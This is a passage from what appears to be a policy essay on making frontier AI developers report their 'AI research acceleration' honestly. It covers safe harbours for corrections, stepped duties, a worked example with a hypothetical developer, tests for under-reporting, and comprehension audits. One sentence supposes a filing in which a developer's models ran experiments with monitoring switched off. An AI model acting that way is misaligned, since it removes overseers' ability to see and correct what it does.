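| 50% | $300 million | $200 million |

If the chance of proof is 10%, no discount on the fine can make a correction worthwhile, because the duties alone cost more than the expected cost of silence. Even with the whole fine waived, the chance of proof would have to exceed about 17%. Graduated obligations make this threshold much lower. If they cost $100 million more per unit of acceleration, the developer avoided only $20 million by filing 1.9x, so a full waiver would make correction worthwhile at any chance above about 4%.

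Waiving the duties that a developer avoided by under-reporting would defeat the purpose of the safe harbour, because the developer could under-report every quarter and confess whenever an audit looked likely. The regulator should instead follow the EPA, which keeps the right to collect the economic benefit of a violation. Some benefits are hard to return, however. A developer that skipped a 30-day wait before a release can't give back the 30 days, so the rule could add them to the wait before its next model.

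### Which disclosures to protect

A safe harbour for AI research acceleration would have to cover three kinds of candour, each with its own protection.

| Disclosure | Protection | What the developer still owes |
|---|---|---|
| An early high estimate, filed before the prescribed calculation is finished | No fine if it proves too high; no new duties for 30 days while the independent measurer checks it | Duties at the confirmed figure |
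| An upward correction | A waived or reduced fine for the earlier report | All duties avoided so far, with interest, and duties at the new figure immediately |
| A range | Nobody may treat the top of the range as an admission that the developer had reached it | Any fee for ranges that repeatedly miss |

The 30-day grace period matters because the first people to suspect a jump are usually researchers with rough evidence. If their estimate triggered duties at once, managers would tell them to wait for the final analysis. The drawback is that a developer's acceleration can keep rising before the duties apply. If it doubles every year, it would go from 2x to about 2.12x in 30 days. Developers should get the grace period only once for each step in the schedule, or they could keep delaying their duties by labelling every estimate as early.

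Protection from lawsuits would have to be new, because the securities rule covers forecasts, and a figure for last quarter's acceleration describes the past. Investors might sue if a high estimate proved wrong and the share price fell. People harmed by an AI system might use a filing of 3x to argue that the developer knew how quickly the risks were growing. The law could deal with both by providing:

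> No party may use a protected filing, or the fact that the developer made it, as evidence against the developer in a private lawsuit. This rule does not protect any record that exists apart from the filing.

Without the second sentence, a developer could shield damaging memos by attaching them to a filing. The clause doesn't bind the regulator, which needs those memos to prove understatement, so state privilege laws that also keep audits from regulators would be a poor template. A state couldn't write the whole protection, because it can't control what evidence a federal court hears in a securities case. Only Congress could limit that evidence or restrain officials elsewhere in the federal government.

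The agency could keep each developer's filings confidential, as the state AI laws already do with risk summaries. A developer should lose this confidentiality if it publishes a lower figure than the one it filed. Otherwise it could be candid with the regulator and still tell the public that its research had barely sped up.

### Conditions for protection

**Promptness.** The EPA's experience suggests that 10 days is too short for a full explanation. A developer could send a one-page notice with the new figure within 10 days of learning of the error, and the supporting analysis within 30. If it plans to release a model within those 10 days, it should send the notice before the release. Both periods should start when any employee or agent has a reasonable basis for thinking the figure is materially wrong, much as under the EPA's Audit Policy, so that executives can't delay the deadlines by avoiding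 reports of the error.

To qualify for protection, a correction should include every estimate of research speed that staff made for the period, including the ones managers rejected. A developer that left out a higher estimate would lose the protection. Without this rule, a developer that filed an estimate of 1.9x and privately believes 2.3x might correct to 2x and claim protection.

**Preserved records.** The developer must still have the records behind both figures, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the correction is complete.

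The Audit Policy covers only violations that a company finds through monitoring the law didn't already require. A safe harbour for AI developers should leave out this condition, because it would exclude nearly every correction under a statute that makes developers measure their acceleration every quarter.

The discount should depend on who already knows about the error. If the developer found it in its own review, the regulator could waive the whole fine for a report made within 10 days and charge a small fine after that. In the example above, a 75% discount leaves $125 million to pay, which is too much to persuade a developer to report if it sees a 20% chance of getting caught. Once an employee has complained internally, that chance may be nearer 50%, and a 75% discount is enough. After the regulator has announced an audit of the figure, it should offer no discount.

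The regulator can still impose full penalties on a developer that deliberately understates its capability gains and doesn't correct the report in time. The same applies to a developer that destroys records, retaliates against whoever found the error, files nothing, or files a correction it knows is still too low. The safe harbour also shouldn't excuse dangerous conduct described in a filing. If a developer reports that its models ran experiments with the monitoring switched off, the regulator should be able to investigate the experiments and punish any violation it can prove from other records.

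Repeated use of the safe harbour needs a limit, as Southwest's disclosures show. The EPA's three-year bar on repeat violations would be too strict, because an honest developer in a fast-moving field will sometimes have to correct its reports upwards several times. After a third upward correction in two years, the developer could instead be required to change its method or accept an outside estimate before it gets any further protection. Different officials should decide whether to accept each correction and whether to close it, and neither should be allowed to take a job handling the developer's filings for two years afterwards.

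## A worked reporting scheme and the signs that it is failing

The scheme below combines the six designs in one law for five frontier developers. It is only an illustration, and a drafter could justify different numbers.

1. Every quarter, each developer files its AI research acceleration as a central estimate with an 80% range. A prescribed method fixes the tests, the dates, the comparison period and the internal models that count.
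2. A figure below 1.5x triggers no duties. At 1.5x, and again at every 0.25x above it, the developer must wait 12 more days before releasing a new model and run a few extra tests. If it releases one model a quarter, each step costs it about $25 million a quarter.
3. The regulator assigns a measurer to each developer and pays it from a levy on all five. The measurer works inside the company, confirms the inputs and checks the calculation.
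4. A second team repeats one filing in five, which the regulator draws by lot.
5. A developer pays a fine for a false or missing figure, but never for a high one.
6. Employees and contractors can take a record that contradicts the filing to the regulator, with legal protection and a reward.
7. A developer that corrects its figure within ten days of learning of an error pays for the duties it avoided, but no fine.

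Several of these parts have support from inside the industry. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recommend that policymakers consider standardized reports to governments and outside auditors. They also suggest placing auditors inside certain AI companies, much as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

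ARI's plan is the closest existing proposal. It would pass verifiers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. But ARI sees no healthy market for verifiers yet, so government examiners would do all the verification at first. If enough good verifiers appeared, each developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk, and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

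### One developer over four quarters

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Halden, has true figures of 1.4x, 1.7x, 2.1x and 2.8x in four successive quarters. A proven false report costs it $300 million in fines and other losses. The chance of discovery and proof is five times the square of the gap between the true and reported figures, up to 100%, so it is 5% for a gap of 0.1x, 20% for 0.2x and 45% for 0.3x.

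The table compares the steps with a single threshold at 2x that costs $100 million a quarter. Both have the same checks and fines, so the differences between them come only from the schedule of duties. The gain is what Halden saves with its most profitable false report, minus the expected sanction.

| Quarter | True figure | Honest cost under steps | Gain from understating under steps | Honest cost under threshold | Gain from understating under threshold |
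|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4x | Nothing | None | Nothing | None |
| 2 | 1.7x | $25 million | None | Nothing | None |
| 3 | 2.1x | $75 million | $10 million | $100 million | $85 million |
| 4 | 2.8x | $150 million | $21 million | $100 million | None |

In the second quarter, Halden could save $25 million by reporting just under 1.5x, but the expected sanction for a gap of 0.2x is $60 million. In the third quarter, it could avoid one step by reporting just under 2x, with an expected sanction of $15 million. Under the single threshold, the same false report would save it $100 million. In the fourth quarter, Halden would have to hide 0.8x to get below the single threshold, and the regulator would almost certainly prove a gap that large. Under the stepped scheme, it could avoid the step at 2.75x by hiding little more than 0.05x.

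The regulator would see much the same figures under either schedule, with a report of about 1.99x in the third quarter. But Halden would still owe $50 million for that quarter under the steps, and nothing under the threshold. The steps do more to weaken the incentive to under-report when a developer is slower. A developer that stayed at 2.1x for all four quarters would gain $40 million by under-reporting if the steps applied, compared with $340 million under the threshold.

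Nobody has measured the real chances of proof. If they were half as high as assumed, Halden's total gain would rise from $31 million to about $41 million under the steps, and from $85 million to about $93 million under the threshold.

The grace period also works better with small steps. Suppose Halden files just under 2x in the third quarter, and within a week an employee's complaint raises the chance of proof to 20%. Under the steps, silence would cost an expected $65 million (20% of $325 million, which is the $300 million plus the $25 million it avoided) and a correction would cost $25 million, so Halden would correct the filing. Under the threshold, silence would cost an expected $80 million and a correction would cost $100 million, so Halden would keep quiet.

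### Where the parts conflict

Smaller steps would reduce Halden's gain further. If the wait grew continuously, by half a day for every 0.01x, the most profitable understatement would be about 0.03x and would gain Halden less than $2 million. But money would then depend on differences that no method can measure, and a developer would have something to dispute in every filing, whereas a developer in the middle of a step has little to dispute. A continuous wait is probably still worth trying, since anyone can count days. The extra tests should stay in steps, because staff have to know which ones to prepare.

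The conflict between information-only reporting and growing duties cannot be fully resolved. Above 1.5x, an honest figure costs Halden money, even if the law calls the reporting information-only. Even at 1.4x, Halden can foresee the first step and may start building a history of low figures. Basing the duties on the measurer's figure instead of Halden's filing would help only partly, because Halden would then have a reason to distort the records that the measurer uses. The law can at least guarantee that a figure will trigger nothing beyond the published schedule.

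Confidentiality protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from checking the figure, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed reports for the government and more general ones for the public. In this scheme, the regulator and the second team would receive everything, and the public would get the estimate, range and method one quarter later. Halden would already be at 2.8x by the time rivals learned it had reached 2.1x.

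Sharing secrets with more people also gives thieves more targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The second team should therefore work on the developer's premises and take no data away.

A developer that knowingly files a low figure has a grace period of ten days from the filing date to correct it. The regulator should wait until day eleven to draw lots for second measurements, because the fines are weaker if a developer can see whether the regulator picks its filing before deciding to correct it. Similarly, ARI would protect a developer that corrects its own filing in good faith, but no examination result would give a developer immunity from other claims.

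### What to drop first

If money is short, the regulator should let developers calculate their own figures but keep repeating a random sample of the measurements. Five developers together make 20 filings a year. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, so measuring every filing as thoroughly would take about ten people, while repeating four would take two. Skilled people may be scarcer than money, though. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than enough to pay ten people, but few people have the skills.

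If the law gives an agency only the power to ask for reports, as New York's may, the first part of the scheme to drop should be the duties that grow with the reported figure. The agency would lose its automatic response to a high figure, but the figures it collected would probably be more accurate, because those duties are the main reason to understate.

If developers won't open their records or internal models, the drafter should drop the acceleration figure. The regulator could still collect computing totals from suppliers' bills and run fixed tests on released models. Keeping a $25 million step tied to a figure nobody can check would be the worst choice, because it would reward the least honest developer.

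Even with all of these cuts, the scheme should keep the insider channel. It costs little to run when nobody uses it, and it may be the only check left where access is poor.

### Testing for failure with five developers

Each sign below has an honest explanation as well as a suspicious one, so it should lead to an inspection rather than a fine.

| Sign | Test within one company | Honest explanation |
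|---|---|---|
| Figures rest just under a step | Move the steps and see whether the figures follow | The pace has levelled off |
| Private documents contain higher figures | Compare the filing with a random sample of board papers, chip orders and release plans | Planners prepare for the fastest case |
| Revisions arrive late and go upwards | Recalculate each old quarter a year later by the same method | Some results take months to arrive |
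| The figure drifts away from outside indices | Track changes in the gap, and retest each model on its release | Released models lag behind internal ones |

The usual statistical test for bunching needs more data than so few companies can provide. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, sorts contracts worth between half and one and a half times a legal threshold into 100 bins. It then fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold and looks for an excess of contracts just below the threshold. Five developers filing quarterly would need 50 years to put an average of ten reported figures in each bin.

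Larger samples don't fully solve the problem. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) treats bunching as a lump of values at exactly one point in an otherwise smooth distribution. A smooth distribution can have a peak so narrow that it looks like a lump, so a broad class of tests detects real bunching no more often than it raises false alarms.

A test that looks for values at the exact point avoids this problem. If a developer put a tenth of its filings at exactly 1.99x, the test would have a 34% chance of catching at least one such filing among four and an 88% chance among twenty. But the developer could evade the test by reporting 1.98x one quarter and 1.97x the next.

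The Colombian study's two supporting checks are more useful here than its main test. First, a cluster caused by a threshold should move when the threshold moves, unlike a cluster at round numbers. Second, contracts with no value limit should show no cluster. An AI regulator could move every step by 0.1x after a year and see whether Halden's figures moved too. It could also compare Halden's filings with estimates that trigger no duty, such as the forecasts behind the company's chip orders.

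Counting how often each developer's reported figure falls just below a step can help the regulator decide whom to inspect. With steps 0.25x apart, a changing figure should land in the 0.05x just below a step about one time in five. An honest developer's figure would land there in at least three of four quarters about 2.7% of the time. Among five honest developers, the chance that this happens to at least one is about 13%, so the regulator should expect some false alarms. The count is uninformative for a developer whose true pace stays at 1.97x all year, because its honest figure would be just below a step every quarter.

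To check a filing against private documents, the measurer could rank the filed figure among ten internal estimates for the same quarter. If Halden chose its filings without bias, the filed figure would be the lowest of the eleven about once in eleven quarters. The measurer should also compare how much doubt the filing and the private documents express. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below 2x, while the private version, according to Brinsa, also said it was plausible that the company had passed 2x.

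Honest revisions should go down about as often as up, so at least seven of eight would go up by chance only 3.5% of the time. The regulator must compare estimates for the same quarter. For example, Mowshowitz notes that the estimate for Anthropic was at least 1.5x in late September 2026 and about 1.9x by early November. The later estimate included newer models, so the rise doesn't show that the earlier one was too low.

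A steady gap between the filing and an outside index proves little either, because the index's result depends on whose models it includes, as METR found with Anthropic. A sudden change in the gap is more informative. If Halden's filings were 0.4x above an outside index for a year and then matched it in the first quarter when duties applied, the regulator should ask why. Once Halden releases a model, outsiders can also repeat the fixed tests on it and compare their results with the scores Halden filed months earlier.

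### Audits that arrive too late

Illinois's compliance audits will be annual. If an annual audit examined Halden in its first quarter, the latest audited figure would still be 1.4x when the true figure was 2.8x. Even specialist reviews take time. METR reviewed Anthropic's models as they stood on July 15 and published the review on November 5, 113 days later. At the pace of Halden's last quarter, a developer would go from 2.1x to 3x in that time.

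The way a company works can change just as quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 1% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

They also estimate that, after full automation, the pace of research could rise tenfold within about 18 months if the returns to research stayed at the levels in past data and nothing else held progress back. A quarterly filing would then cover two and a half years of progress at the present pace. The law should therefore shorten the reporting period as the figure rises. A month at 6x contains as much progress as a quarter at 2x (six months' worth at the present pace), so filings could become monthly at 6x.

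Halden also needs a way to report a jump between filings. A developer whose central estimate has passed two steps since its last filing could have four business days to report it, the same deadline as in ARI's plan. Parliaments can't write such rules during a jump, which is why Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance.

A country can require filings from any developer that sells to its residents, and it can count affiliates, as the FRONTIER Act does when it adds up AI spending, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). But neither rule covers a foreign developer that keeps its models in its own country. Toner and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act, for example, may not cover a company's internal use of models outside the EU.

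For those developers, the regulator has only tests of released models and whatever intelligence agencies can learn. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using such intelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that countries share incident reports, develop norms for reporting early warning signs, and fund research on how to verify an agreement. Until such an arrangement exists, domestic developers will complain that they wait while foreign rivals release. Any sales they lose to those rivals also make reporting a high figure more costly.

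### Comprehension audits

Any scheme based on a figure needs a maximum acceptable value. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), a proposal from October, would instead tie development to whether staff understand what they are building.

Independent auditors inside the company would pick a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model trains. At short notice, they would question the people responsible for up to, say, 90 minutes. Together, and without using AI, those people would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They wouldn't have to explain why the trained model acts as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

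If the staff fail an audit, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the audited work until the staff fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release. If staff don't understand a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

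Under this proposal, a developer has no acceleration figure to understate. Halden could reach 2.8x without any new duty if its staff kept up with the research, while a developer at 1.2x could fail an audit through carelessness. A government would therefore learn from the audits whether people still understand the research, but not how long it has to prepare for the next model.

Developers would still have something to hide. Staff could cram for the meeting or rehearse answers, which Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent with short notice and follow-up questions. The penalty for failing is also large and abrupt. At $2 million a day, a 30-day pause would cost Halden $60 million, and the decision would depend on one team's judgment of spoken answers. Auditors could come under the same pressure to be lenient as Gujarat's did. The proposal makes the penalty less abrupt by allowing a conditional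 pass, which gives staff a deadline to fill a less critical gap.

No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. Their evidence that people are paying less attention comes from open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on changes with visible AI help as they had on all changes in early 2024. The median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing as many comments as before, spread over more code. Comments are also only a rough sign of understanding, and closed companies may work differently.

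The two schemes could share the auditors inside each company, who would already know its systems and records. The audits would also provide another check on the filed figure. Suppose Halden reports 1.4x, arguing that people still do most of the important research, but one in four of its audits fails because AI did the work and nobody can explain it. The regulator would then have good reason to measure that quarter again.
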